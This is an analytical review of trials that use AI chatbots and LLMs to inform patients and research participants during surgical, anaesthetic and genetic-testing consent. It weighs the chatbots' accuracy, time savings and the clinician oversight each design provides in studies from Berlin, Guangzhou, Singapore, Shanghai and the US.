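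A model's accuracy score can depend as much on the questions as on the model. Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study in Guangzhou, China, reported in *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*. They used GPT-4, an older model than the one in Berlin, and three surgeons gave it full marks for accuracy on the ten questions patients asked most often. Common questions have well-known answers, so a test made up of them will miss the kind of error that the Berlin doctors had to catch.

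### The dislocated hip

One patient asked how doctors treat a dislocated hip, where the ball of the joint has slipped out of its socket. The question was sensible because dislocation is most common immediately after a hip replacement and remains common for three months, according to the Emergency Care Institute's *Hip dislocation* (2016), an Australian clinical guide.

In its answer, ChatGPT wrote that after reduction (putting the ball back into the socket), doctors take an X-ray or an MRI scan to check the hip's position and rule out injuries such as fractures. Donner and colleagues rated this alarming. Doctors must take an X-ray before reduction to rule out a fracture. Afterwards they take a second X-ray, sometimes with a CT scan, but not an MRI scan.

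The order matters because a fracture changes the treatment. FPnotebook, an online medical reference, calls for urgent surgery (open reduction) if the patient has a fracture as well as a dislocation. A doctor who followed ChatGPT's order could pull on a broken hip and discover the break only afterwards.

Most of what ChatGPT wrote was nevertheless correct. Doctors do take an X-ray after reduction and check it for fractures, since the manoeuvre can cause one. Zeng, Qiu and Lan, in *Preprosthesis fracture of femoral and loosening of the femoral prosthesis*, report a case in which it broke the thigh bone and loosened the implant. The MRI scan was a clear mistake, visible to the doctor on the screen. The more serious problem was an X-ray that the passage didn't mention. To catch it, the doctor had to know the right sequence, notice the missing step while reading a fluent answer aloud, and remember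 it until it was time for corrections. Checking whether each statement is true works well against invented facts but could easily miss this omission.

The patient was very unlikely to notice. Patients may even be inclined to believe the software. Healio's *Patients rate ChatGPT health care descriptions as more credible* (2025) reports research in which people having a hip replacement found ChatGPT's descriptions more credible than those of orthopaedic surgeons.

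"Alarming" is probably too strong a word for this error, though. If a patient's hip dislocates, emergency department staff will decide when to take the X-ray, whatever ChatGPT told the patient months earlier. The order of the scans also hardly matters to a patient deciding whether to have the operation, who needs to know how likely a dislocation is and what it would be like. A wrong answer about something patients do themselves, such as stopping a blood thinner, could do far more harm.

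### Corrections at the end

Patients in the ChatGPT groups heard each false answer in a doctor's voice and the correction only at the end of the session. One patient in each group asked seven questions, so an error in the first answer could have gone uncorrected for six more exchanges and might have prompted some of them. The plain ChatGPT group had 15 wrong answers for 12 patients, so the doctor had to remember more than one per patient on average.

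The delay also affects how to interpret the satisfaction scores, because patients rated how well informed they felt straight after ChatGPT's answers, before they learned that some were wrong. All three groups were about equally satisfied at that point, even though more than a third of the answers in one group contained an error, so patients' satisfaction evidently doesn't show whether the information they received was accurate.

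The abstract reports that the RAG group was significantly more satisfied than the plain ChatGPT group, but the researchers mainly tested whether satisfaction rose within each group after using ChatGPT. Satisfaction with being informed rose significantly in the RAG group (p = 0.007) and not quite significantly in the plain ChatGPT group (p = 0.06), which is weak evidence that the groups differed. The RAG group also had more unmet need for information beforehand, so it had more room to improve.

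It isn't known whether the corrections worked. Before the consultation, patients took a nine-question test on hip replacement to confirm that they could follow the explanations, and they averaged 7.9 correct answers. Nobody tested them again afterwards, so a patient may have gone home remembering the false answer instead of the correction, or confusing the two.

The doctors may also have missed some errors. Donner and colleagues write that the doctors in the room identified every wrong answer, but they don't separately count the errors the doctors caught at the time and any that a later reader found. How many errors reach patients uncorrected depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how often the doctor notices, and the study measured only how often the chatbot was wrong. These doctors were unusually well prepared, because they had studied the hospital's question-and-answer material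 before the study.

Patients would not have received the false answers if the doctor had screened them first, as in the Guangzhou trial. There, the doctor shortened each question to 20 words or fewer, an assistant typed it into ChatGPT, and the doctor assessed the answer before passing it on. Gan and colleagues randomly assigned 60 patients awaiting a knee replacement to this procedure or to an ordinary consultation, and 55 completed the study. After the consent discussion, the ChatGPT group averaged 10.5 on a 21-point anxiety scale, compared with 12.8 for the other group. The ChatGPT group was also more satisfied with the information. The patients knew which group they were in, which may have influenced how they rated their anxiety.

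In a letter about the trial, *Comments on "ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty"*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the result depends on how well the surgeon can judge ChatGPT's answers. They asked whether the surgeons were trainees or experienced specialists, and argued that the trial should have controlled for experience. The objection applies even more strongly to Berlin, because the doctors there had to judge the answers while reading them out.

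Reading ChatGPT's answers aloud unfiltered made sense in a study of patients' reactions, but a clinic has no reason to do the same. The doctor can read a 91-word answer silently in well under a minute and correct any errors before the patient hears it.

### Why patients asked more questions

Patients in the RAG group asked more than twice as many questions as those who had only a doctor (p = 0.002). Donner and colleagues call this one of their most striking findings and suggest that patients may have felt more comfortable, autonomous or curious with a chatbot. This could be true, since Sato and colleagues mention that patients in Japan may hold back questions for fear of burdening busy staff, and a chatbot could remove that worry. But the Berlin patients still had to put every question to a doctor, who typed it in and read out the reply, so using the chatbot saved staff hardly any work.

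There are also more mundane explanations for the RAG group's extra questions. A doctor who answers a question about walking may go on to cover driving and stairs, leaving the patient with fewer questions. The typing gives patients time to think of another question. Some may have wanted to try out the chatbot, especially since many people in their sixties had probably never used one in the summer of 2024. And if the RAG group felt less well informed after the doctor's explanation, it had more reason to ask.

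These explanations are hard to separate because the researchers filled the groups one after another instead of assigning patients at random. Anything that changed between May and July could have produced the difference. For instance, the doctors might have become better at inviting questions or quicker with their own explanations. Patients in the plain ChatGPT group were also about seven years younger on average than the others, and ten of the 12 were men, compared with five in the doctor-only group.

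Of the 91 questions in the ChatGPT groups, 39 were about the operation and only eight were about complications. The RAG group asked the most questions, but only two were about complications. The doctor had already explained the risks, so this may mean that the explanation was good. But it also suggests that the extra questions did little to explore the risks of surgery, which are a large part of consent.

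A much larger trial supports the idea that a chatbot can help patients work out what to ask, if its developers design it for that purpose. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, studied 802 American adults who used an AI system from Google before a medical appointment. Some had a version that guided them through structured preparation and drew up a list of questions, while others had a basic chatbot built on the same LLM. Among those who answered a survey afterwards, 81% of the first group felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67% of the second.

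Clinicians also rated a sample of the conversations, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' own. So patients may feel ready for an appointment when a clinician would find gaps in their preparation, and the reverse. The count of questions in Berlin is even weaker evidence that patients understood more or chose better. A second knowledge test after the consultation would have been a much better measure, although it would need to be harder than the first, on which patients already scored 7.9 out of 9.

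### A mild preference for the doctor

The Berlin patients wanted a doctor involved in surgical consent. Their average ratings of whether a human doctor is essential ranged from 5.5 to 6.65 on a seven-point scale, depending on the group and the stage of the consultation.

The researchers also gave the patients a hypothetical choice between lower-quality information from a doctor and much better information from an AI system, without any contact with a doctor. Most patients in every group chose the doctor. The preference was not very strong, with averages from 0.58 to 2.33 on a scale where 1 meant slight and 2 meant moderate.

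The preference was weakest in the RAG group, but it had been weakest there before the consultation began, at 0.83 compared with 1.83 in the plain ChatGPT group, so the difference can't be put down to good answers winning patients over. The preference did not change significantly in any group during the session, though with 12 patients per group, the study could have detected only a large change.

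No patient had tried either arrangement. The doctor was there throughout, and Donner and colleagues acknowledge that patients may have taken this as an endorsement of the chatbot. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how they would feel alone with an app at home. Still, they said they would give up some accuracy to keep a doctor. The researchers didn't ask why, but patients may value reassurance, or want someone to hold responsible, or may not have believed that the AI's information would be better.

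### What the doctor's presence costs

Having a doctor in the room throughout provides strong oversight. The Berlin doctors saw every question and answer, could correct either, and could stop the consultation. They could also see the patient. If Robin asked ChatGPT about hoarseness, a surgeon in the room could ask why Robin wanted to know.

It's hard to see how this saves time. Donner and colleagues suggest that RAG chatbots could reduce the time burden on doctors, but they did not report how long the consultations took. Gan and colleagues didn't track this either, and list it as a limitation of their trial. The Berlin figures allow a rough estimate of the reading time. An average patient in the plain ChatGPT group heard about 920 words of answers, which take about seven minutes to read aloud at 130 words a minute. In the RAG group it was about 400 words, or three minutes. The doctor also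 had to type the questions, wait for the replies and correct the errors, whereas a doctor who knows the answer can usually just say it. Many surgeons spend ten minutes or less on the whole consent discussion.

The arrangement might still be worth the time for a junior doctor who doesn't know the answers. But that doctor is also the least likely to notice when ChatGPT leaves out an X-ray, and can't safely resolve a doubt by asking ChatGPT for its sources. *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of GPT-5, found that the model matched experts on an orthopaedic exam but invented or misrepresented a third of its references.

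## AI explanation before the clinician's consultation in Singapore and Shanghai

A doctor who is present for every exchange between a patient and a chatbot, as in Berlin, can catch mistakes but saves little or no time. Hospitals in Singapore and Shanghai have tried letting patients use the AI before they see the clinician. Both reported much shorter consultations in randomised trials in 2026.

### From chatbot to anaesthetist to record

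Singapore General Hospital tested a multilingual chatbot called PEAR (Preoperative Education of Anaesthesia Risks), which uses RAG to base its explanations on the hospital's consent materials. *Conversational AI Establishes Patient Understanding Before Clinician Contact* (Ke, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 130 adults awaiting planned surgery to either PEAR followed by a consultation or a consultation alone.

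According to the trial's registration, first posted in 2025 and republished by Syfrah, patients in the PEAR group used the chatbot at the clinic before meeting the anaesthetist. They could explore topics at their own pace, ask questions in everyday language and go back over anything unclear. They then had the usual consultation, where the anaesthetist dealt with any remaining questions. PEAR seems to have supplied part of the medical record too, because Ke includes documentation in the time saved and reports that clinicians found inaccuracies in the notes.

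The consultation involves more than explaining risks. According to Singapore General Hospital's *Preparing you for surgery beyond fasting instructions* (2025), doctors at the clinic listen to the patient's heart and lungs, ask about coughs, and check for loose teeth, which can fall into the lung when an anaesthetist puts instruments in the mouth. They also review medicines such as blood thinners and may postpone surgery if a patient's diabetes is badly controlled. The anaesthesia team for the operation later reviews the plan made at the clinic. PEAR could take over some of the explaining, but a doctor still had to examine the patient and plan the anaesthetic.

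### How to show that two groups did equally well

After the consultation, patients in both groups used a five-point scale to rate their understanding of the risks, their confidence in the anaesthetic plan, and their ability to recall and explain the main risks. Ke wanted to show that the PEAR group did as well as the control group. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it only checks whether a difference is too large to put down to chance, and a small study can easily miss a real difference.

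An equivalence test starts with a margin, which is the smallest difference that the researchers would consider important. Ke set it in advance at 0.5 points. If δ is the true difference in average rating (PEAR minus control), the test has to rule out two possibilities:

- δ ≤ −0.5, which would mean that patients rate themselves substantially lower with PEAR
- δ ≥ 0.5, which would mean that they rate themselves substantially higher

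Researchers usually test each possibility at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

| What patients rated | Average difference | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the risks | −0.03 | −0.19 to 0.13 |
| Confidence in the anaesthetic plan | −0.05 | −0.22 to 0.13 |
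| Ability to recall and explain the risks | 0.12 | −0.07 to 0.32 |

All three intervals lie within the margin, so the trial showed equivalence on all three ratings. With a quarter as many patients, each interval would have been about twice as wide, and the last one would have run from about −0.27 to 0.51. That difference would still not have been significant, because the interval would have included zero. But the trial would not have shown equivalence, because 0.51 is outside the margin.

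A Croatian trial, *No overall differences in breast cancer patients' perception and comprehension* (2026), had a similar result. The researchers gave 133 patients plain-language summaries of medical evidence, written either by ChatGPT or by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews such evidence. They found no significant overall difference on any measure. Later tests showed that comprehension was equivalent for the two kinds of summary, but did not show equivalence for patients' confidence in their decisions. On one of the two topics, patients who read ChatGPT's summary were significantly more confident.

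Ke's margin of half a point was fairly generous. The groups would differ by that much if half the patients in one group ticked "agree" instead of "strongly agree". Assuming 65 patients per group, the widths of the intervals also suggest that the ratings had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, so the margin was most of a standard deviation. The generous margin hardly affects the result, though, because the intervals are much narrower than it. With a margin of 0.25 points, PEAR would still have passed on the first two ratings, and would have missed on the third only because patients might have done better with PEAR by more than that.

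A more serious limitation is that PEAR only had to match routine consultations. Ke built it because patients understand the risks of anaesthesia poorly despite those consultations. Matching them is useful if it saves time, but it leaves patients' understanding about where it was.

### Before the anaesthetist arrived

Ke also makes the stronger claim that PEAR established patients' understanding before they met a clinician. Patients who had just used PEAR rated their understanding about as highly as control patients did after a full consultation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

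This is weaker evidence than the equivalence result, because a non-significant difference doesn't rule out a real one. But the trial was probably large enough that a big difference was unlikely to go undetected. If patients' ratings varied as little before the consultation as after it, a gap of a quarter of a point would have been significant.

The bigger problem is that these ratings measure perceived understanding. A patient who has misunderstood a risk may still feel well informed and give a high rating.

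The researchers originally planned to test what patients knew. An early version of the registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Effectiveness of Large Language Model for Anaesthesia and Procedural Consent*, lists a multiple-choice test scored from 0 to 20 as the main measure, along with an anxiety questionnaire. Syfrah's later copy lists the three self-ratings as the main measure and does not list the test or the anxiety questionnaire among the outcomes. Ke's abstract reports no results from either the test or the questionnaire.

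The hospital submitted an update to the registration on 30 April 2026, three days after the last patient's visit, but it may have changed the main measure in an earlier update. The change could have an innocent reason, such as a test that took too long in a busy clinic. It would be more worrying if the researchers had already seen the results when they made the change.

Patients' self-rated confidence in the anaesthetic plan is also hard to interpret, because they rated it before the anaesthetist had seen them and decided on a plan. A high rating may have reflected trust in the hospital more than understanding.

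Patients liked the arrangement, and 63% preferred AI-assisted education to a traditional consultation. Most of the Berlin patients preferred a doctor, but their alternative was an AI system with no doctor. The Singapore patients knew they would see an anaesthetist anyway.

### Nineteen minutes and one encounter in six

PEAR reduced the combined time for consultation and documentation by 19.3 minutes per patient. The hospital's preoperative clinic sees about 120 patients a day, so the same reduction for every patient would save nearly 39 hours of staff time a day. Ke estimates a net benefit of about 0.99 million Singapore dollars (US$0.78 million) a year for one hospital.

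PEAR wouldn't suit every one of those patients, though. The trial excluded people who had a life-threatening illness or cognitive impairment, were having emergency surgery, couldn't read, or didn't know English, Mandarin, Malay or Tamil. Many of the excluded people probably need longer consultations than the trial's patients did.

The time saving is also surprisingly large. Ke led the development of another chatbot, PEACH, which helps the hospital's doctors plan care and write documents. SingHealth's *SGH-grown PEACH keeps patients safe* (2025), a press release from the hospital's parent group, reports that PEACH saves nearly six minutes of documentation per patient. If PEAR saved as much paperwork time, the other 13 minutes must have come from the consultation, presumably because anaesthetists skipped what PEAR had already explained. According to the registration reproduced by MedPath, clinicians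 were to record the time themselves. They probably knew which patients had used PEAR, so enthusiasm for the project could have influenced how long they took.

Clinicians found inaccuracies in the documentation in 16.9% of encounters, which could be 11 of the 65 patients in the PEAR group or 22 of all 130 patients. Ke's abstract classes every inaccuracy as minor or moderate but doesn't describe any of them or explain how clinicians found them. Clinicians who checked each record against the patient's conversation with PEAR would probably have found more errors than clinicians who just noticed mistakes as they worked.

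The record could also be incomplete. Suppose Robin tells the chatbot that an aunt nearly died under anaesthetic, but the record leaves this out. Some dangerous reactions to anaesthetics run in families, so the anaesthetist needs to know. An anaesthetist who saves time by relying on the record instead of asking about relatives may miss this. The trial doesn't show how much of the 19.3 minutes would be left if clinicians checked every record thoroughly.

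The 16.9% figure also covers only the documentation. PEAR could give a patient a wrong explanation even when the record is accurate, and Ke's abstract gives no error rate for the explanations.

### Thirteen questions per patient in Shanghai

Urologists at the Fudan University Shanghai Cancer Center ran a larger trial with men newly diagnosed with prostate cancer who were about to have their prostates removed. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* reported the results after a conference in February 2026. The researchers randomly assigned patients by hospital room, so men who shared a room were in the same group. An LLM-based system wrote personalised answers for 138 patients, and the other 130 had the standard preparation. Both groups were also meant to have the usual talk with a surgeon.

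The researchers collected 3,507 questions from patients between April and November 2025, or about 13 per patient. That is three times the average in Berlin's RAG group, whose patients had to ask a doctor each question.

| | AI-assisted | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Median anxiety score (0–21) | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Doctors' workload score (0–100) | 37 | 54 |
| Average communication time | 10.8 minutes | 19.4 minutes |

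All three differences were highly significant (p < 0.001). The communication time fell by 8.6 minutes, or 44%.

The anxiety score comes from the GAD-7, a seven-item questionnaire. Doctors usually interpret a score of 5 to 9 as mild anxiety and anything lower as minimal, so the typical patient scored in the minimal range in the AI group and in the mild range in the other group. But the GAD-7 asks how people have felt over the past two weeks. If a patient fills it in soon after getting the AI's answers, most of that period was before the answers. Some patients may have been reporting their relief at that moment, or trying to help the researchers.

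The trial also excluded men with a history of severe mental illness, which it defined to include anxiety disorders and insomnia. It therefore provides little evidence about the patients whose anxiety would most concern a surgeon.

Assigning whole rooms was sensible, since a patient might otherwise have read the AI's answers over a neighbour's shoulder. But men who share a room can calm or frighten each other, so assigning 268 patients this way provides less evidence than assigning them individually. The differences are probably large enough to remain in an analysis that accounted for this.

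The workload result is somewhat more convincing than the anxiety result, because the researchers tried to keep the doctors from knowing which patients had used the AI. A surgeon might still have guessed if a patient arrived with most questions already answered. The doctors rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire that covers factors such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

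In an exploratory analysis, the AI's answers reduced patients' anxiety and improved their mood even without a consultation. This is encouraging, but patients can be calm without being well informed. Removing the prostate can cause incontinence and impotence, and an answer that played down those risks would probably calm patients too.

### Who checked the answers

In the Shanghai trial, researchers were to verify every AI answer before a patient received it, according to BiotechHunter's *AI-LLM Communication Aid in Prostate Cancer Care (AI-CAP)*, a copy of the trial's registration. The copy published by ClinicalTrials.Veeva under the same title describes the AI's materials as "clinician-reviewed", so the reviewers were probably clinicians on the research team. Neither copy specifies whether they were surgeons or what they had to check. A registration is only a plan, but the researchers now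 want to reduce manual review, which implies that they did carry it out.

It's unclear whether the trial's measure of workload included this review. Communication time fell by 8.6 minutes per patient, and the average patient had 13 questions. If the 10.8 minutes don't include reviewing, the saving disappears if a reviewer spends about 40 seconds on each answer, which is long enough to read about 160 words but not to look anything up. The arrangement could still be worthwhile if a nurse or junior doctor did the reviewing and saved a senior surgeon's time.

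The researchers plan to identify questions that the AI shouldn't answer and send those to doctors, so that people have less to review. If the remaining answers then go straight to patients, clinicians would handle only the questions the software refers to them, instead of approving every answer. The trial would be poor evidence for such a system, because it tested answers that people had checked. Patients might be just as calm without the checks, since they can't see which errors a reviewer would have removed.

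Sorting the questions also wouldn't catch every kind of error. It could help with a man who asks whether to stop his heart medicine, or who writes that he no longer wants the operation. But the Berlin patient's question about a dislocated hip was ordinary, so a sorting system would probably have left it to the AI, and the answer was wrong. Even if only 1% of unreviewed answers contained an error, about one in eight patients with 13 questions would get at least one wrong answer. The hospital could instead keep reviewing every answer about medication and a random sample of the others, which would save time and show how often the AI is wrong.

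Fudan University is planning another trial, listed in Tundra Space's *AI-Assisted Patient Support in mHSPC*, for men whose prostate cancer has spread. The men will use an AI agent through WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. People expect quick replies in a messaging app, so it would be harder to have someone check each answer before the patient sees it.

### What is left for the consultation

Ke proposes that clinicians use the consultation to check what patients have understood, put it in context and make the decision with them. This is a sensible use of the time, provided that the hospital leaves clinicians some of the 19 minutes.

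Verifying means checking both the patient's understanding and the record. Asking the patient to explain the main risks in their own words (teach-back) takes a minute or two and is much more informative than a rating out of five. The anaesthetist should also ask again about medicines, allergies, previous anaesthetics and relatives, even if the record already has answers. Patients may find the repetition tedious, so it helps to explain why it is needed.

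The clinician also has to adapt the information to the patient. A survey of patients in Singapore, *Defining reasonable patient standard and preference for shared decision making*, found that they wanted very different amounts of information. About 41% wanted to know every possible risk of anaesthesia, 20% only the dangerous ones and 20% only the common ones, while 17% didn't want to know any. A chatbot can accommodate these differences better than a leaflet, because patients choose what to read.

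But if Robin asks only about dangerous risks, the chatbot may never mention hoarseness. An anaesthetist who knows that Robin sings can bring it up and might use a smaller breathing tube. A patient who doesn't want to hear about any risks may trust the doctors completely or be too frightened to ask, and the clinician should find out which.

*Ethical decision making in airway management*, a position statement by the Difficult Airway Society, treats consent to anaesthesia as separate from consent to surgery. It warns that discussing alternatives to the proposed anaesthetic may reopen the discussion about surgery. A patient who learns from a chatbot that some operations can be done under a spinal anaesthetic may want to know whether theirs can. The answer depends on the operation and the patient's health, so it has to come from someone who has examined the patient and can change the plan.

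The statement also recommends giving patients information on a separate occasion before the preoperative visit when surgery is planned. This supports using a chatbot first, but the Singapore patients used PEAR and saw the anaesthetist in the same visit, which left them little time to think. Patients could instead use it at home a week earlier. Robin might then decide before the visit to postpone the operation until after a concert, and would need to see a clinician with the authority to agree to a new date.

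## Genetic testing chatbots with a clinician available on request

The Singapore patients who used PEAR all saw an anaesthetist afterwards. At some American genetics services, a person considering a genetic test or study can go through the whole explanation with a chatbot, and talks to a human only if they ask to or if something in the chat triggers a referral. The main reason for trying this is a shortage of genetic counsellors, the specialists who explain such tests.

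Gia (Genetic Information Assistant), made by the testing company Invitae, is the most widely used of these chatbots. In a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Chatbots in Genetic Counseling Practice*, only 18 of 204 genetic counsellors and students used or recommended a clinical genetics chatbot, and 16 of those 18 used Gia. According to Invitae's *Meet Gia®*, in ordinary care the patient gets a link before an appointment, enters a family history and learns about the test, and the clinician then receives a summary. Researchers have also used Gia to take consent.

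### A script with branches

Most genetics chatbots are closer to an interactive leaflet than to ChatGPT. Genetic counsellors and doctors write every message in advance, and users move through the messages mostly by tapping prepared replies. Everyone sees the essential information. At certain points, users can ask for more detail and read an extra message or two before returning to the main path.

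Some versions also accept typed questions. The software looks for a matching question that the authors have already answered and returns their answer. If it finds no match, it emails the question to the genetic counselling team. LENOHA, the Japanese system, sent unmatched questions to a small-talk model instead.

In *Augmenting research consent*, Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) stress that Gia is not an LLM, and say they knew of no LLM that researchers had built and tried for research consent. A scripted chatbot can't hallucinate, and an ethics board can read the whole script before anyone uses it, but the chatbot can't deal with anything its writers didn't foresee.

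*Kauro, a graph-based chatbot for high-fidelity information transmission conversations* (King, Barrick and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source successor to the Gia consent chat. People write or approve every message, users can arrange to speak to staff at any step, and anyone who scores less than 10 out of 10 on a quiz must speak to staff before joining the study. Because users can always contact the team, King and colleagues deliberately accept that Kauro can't answer unexpected questions. This assumes that users will notice when they need to contact the team.

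In focus groups with 62 members of a genetic research programme in Pennsylvania, participants supported using chatbots for research consent, although only about 16% had heard of chatbots and 8% had used one. They were mostly over 55 and had already joined one genetic study, so they may have been unusually willing. They were also only giving opinions, so the focus groups can't show how often people would need a human when making a real decision.

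### Joining a rare disease study

In *Using a chat-based informed consent tool in large-scale genomic research*, Savage, LoTempio and colleagues (2023) tried Gia on real consent decisions. Their study looks for the genetic causes of undiagnosed conditions, mostly in children, and staff didn't have enough time to talk to every family. Several of the researchers worked for Invitae.

1. Each family chose between a conversation with staff and a link to the chat.
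2. Users of the chat read the script at their own pace and could stop and come back later.
3. They then took a quiz of ten questions. After a wrong answer, the software explained the right one and repeated the question at the end.
4. Users who got everything right by the second attempt could complete their consent. If they missed the same question twice, the software emailed staff, who contacted them.

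Between June and December 2022, 54 families chose the chat and 74 chose staff. The median time from referral to consent was 5 days with the chat and 16 days with staff (p = 0.02). The chat took a median of 44 minutes, including breaks, compared with 76 minutes for a video call. Much of the time saved probably came from not having to find an appointment, since more than a third of chat users finished outside 9 am to 7 pm on weekdays.

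But the families picked their own route, so those who picked the chat may have been keener or less busy. *Chatbot-assisted Informed Consent in Genomics Research* describes a larger group of 1,010 people, about 20% of whom chose Gia. Those who chose it enrolled in 48 days on average, compared with 58 for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

Of the 59 people who took the quiz in the smaller study, 45 passed on the first attempt and 12 on the second. Staff contacted the other two, who failed twice. Users could also ask for a person at any point, but Savage and colleagues do not report how many did. All children aged 7 to 17 had an appointment, because staff sought their agreement in conversation after a parent had consented.

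Seven people were wrong about whether they would benefit from the study, where the right answer was "maybe, but not necessarily", and four were wrong about whether it had any risks. These errors matter because a parent who expects a diagnosis, for example, may be agreeing to something quite different from what the researchers are offering. Most people corrected themselves at the second attempt, but they had read the right answer only a few minutes earlier, so this is weak evidence that they understood it. The families who spoke to staff took no quiz, so they may have had just as many misunderstandings.

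Results from the larger group hint at what a specialist might add. Participants had to decide whether to learn about secondary findings, which are medically important results unrelated to the condition under study. Of those who used Gia, 98% said yes, compared with 99% of those who spoke to a research coordinator and 90% of those who spoke to a genetic counsellor. The counsellors may have seen different families, or spent longer on the reasons some people prefer not to know. If they did spend longer on those reasons, some Gia users might have declined after the same discussion, but they would have had no reason to ask for it.

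### BRIDGE

The largest test of a genetics chatbot is the BRIDGE trial, which Kaphingst, Kohlmann and colleagues ran at health systems in Utah and New York and reported in *Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* (2024). Patients were deciding whether to be tested for inherited cancer risk as part of their clinical care. Software searched medical records for adults who had not had cancer but whose family history qualified them for testing. The researchers randomly assigned these patients to two groups, inviting 1,554 to use a scripted chat on Invitae's platform and 1,519 to book an appointment with a genetic counsellor.

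| | Chatbot | Genetic counsellor |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the chat or appointment | 400 (25.7%) | 361 (23.8%) |
| Ordered a genetic test | 233 (15.0%) | 275 (18.1%) |
| Completed the test | 191 (12.3%) | 206 (13.6%) |

This was an equivalence trial, like the one in Singapore. The researchers set margins of 11 percentage points for finishing the chat or appointment and 5 points for completing the test, and both results were within them. The result for test completion is less reassuring, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 3.7 points lower with the chatbot to 1.1 points higher, and a 3.7-point drop would be over a quarter of the counsellor group's completion rate. Significantly fewer people in the chatbot group ordered a test.

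These figures measure uptake rather than informed choice, since someone who fully understands the test may still decline it. Kaphingst and colleagues do cite a small randomised trial in which women with breast cancer had similar knowledge and satisfaction whether a chatbot or a genetic counsellor had prepared them for testing.

In BRIDGE, only eight of the 481 people who opened the chat asked to meet a genetic counsellor. Far more had contact with a person, because genetic counselling assistants contacted patients in the chatbot group for safety, to confirm their decision before ordering a test, and followed up with people who had not finished the chat.

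That call may have affected who ordered a test. In *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services*, Yi, Kaiser-Jackson and colleagues (2025) found from the transcripts that 315 of the 391 people who finished the chat said they wanted the test. The whole chatbot group ordered only 233 tests, so at least 82 people told the chatbot they wanted one but didn't order it. Some may never have had the call. Others may have changed their minds when a person asked, and a system that ordered tests automatically would have sent them kits anyway.

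### People who don't know to ask

The BRIDGE transcripts also show which optional information people chose to read. The chat offered nine additional topics, and 302 of the 391 people who finished it opened the first, on the basics of genetics. Only four opened the one on risk percentages. Nobody opened "uncertainty in risk", so none of them saw its explanation of why cancer risks come as a range or its suggestion to see a genetic counsellor about their personal risk.

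The chat used breast cancer as its main example and offered others on request. Of these people, 116 qualified for testing because of a family history of pancreatic cancer, but only three people opened the pancreatic cancer example.

Only 41 people typed questions, 62 in total, most often about cost and insurance cover. People know when they lack this kind of information. But a woman who wrongly believes that a negative result means she can't get breast cancer sees no reason to ask about it, and she will probably finish the chat sooner than someone with doubts.

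Kaphingst and colleagues interpret the small number of requests for a counsellor as a sign that patients found the chatbot acceptable. They may be right, and most people may have learned all they needed from the script. But people who misunderstood without noticing would also be likely to make few requests. In the rare disease study, 14 of 59 people (24%) got at least one quiz question wrong after finishing the chat. In BRIDGE, fewer than 2% of those who started the chat asked for a counsellor. The two chats differed, so the comparison is rough, but a request button alone would probably have missed most of those 14 people.

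The people who asked questions seem to have been the hesitant ones. Their odds of choosing the test were about half those of people who asked nothing, although the link was no longer significant in an analysis that included race and ethnicity and left out 34 people missing that information. Yi and colleagues suggest that people who want a lot of information find it harder to decide on the spot, and recommend following up with them. Such follow-up is worthwhile, but it would miss people who misunderstood something and felt sure they were right.

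As people get used to AI, they may become too confident that they can judge the health information it gives them. In a May 2026 poll of American adults, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 69% of those who used AI for health information at least monthly felt able to tell whether it was true, compared with 51% of those who used it less often or never. Regular users may be better at this, but the poll didn't test them.

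People also often stop at the AI's answer when nobody arranges the next step. According to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 42% of American adults who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year did not follow up with a health professional. This figure covers general use of AI, not supervised consent, and includes people who looked up a cold and didn't need a doctor. Still, a hospital that makes clinician contact optional shouldn't assume that patients will ask for it.

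A safer design brings in a clinician without relying on the patient's judgement, for example after a failed quiz, when a question has no approved answer, or through a call before the test goes ahead. Staff can also start the conversation. *Patients' and healthcare professionals' experiences with implementing the Rosa chatbot* describes how clinicians in western Norway introduced a genetics chatbot called Rosa to cancer patients during consultations, and nurses later checked whether the patients had questions. Being asked makes it easier for a shy patient to speak up. A patient with a false belief may still answer that everything is clear, so the nurse would learn more from teach-back, in which patients explain the information in their own words.

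### Five ways to use an LLM in research consent

An LLM could answer questions a script can't and check participants' understanding with teach-back. But nobody can approve its replies in advance, so more of the oversight has to happen during or after the conversation.

Research consent normally has two parts, an information sheet and a conversation with a researcher. Ethics boards check the sheet closely, often down to the exact wording, but mostly leave the conversation to the researcher. Allen and colleagues set out five models, which differ in the part the LLM takes over.

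| Model | What the LLM does | What staff still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement | Answers extra questions | Provide the sheet, hold the conversation and, at least at first, review the LLM's exchanges |
| Replace the sheet | Gives the information in a dialogue | Hold the conversation; the ethics board approves a base script with the minimum content |
| Replace the conversation | Discusses the written sheet with the participant | Monitor transcripts and step in when someone seems confused or hesitant |
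| Replace both | Handles the whole process | Have no routine contact with participants |
| Hybrid | Informs those who choose it | Meet everyone first, offer the traditional route as well, and review the LLM's reports as needed; the ethics board audits a sample of transcripts |

Allen and colleagues consider replacing both parts unlikely to be acceptable in the medium term and recommend the hybrid. The hybrid needs more work from researchers and ethics boards than any other option, because they have to run and check two consent processes side by side. Allen and colleagues acknowledge this and see the hybrid as a route to systems that need less supervision later.

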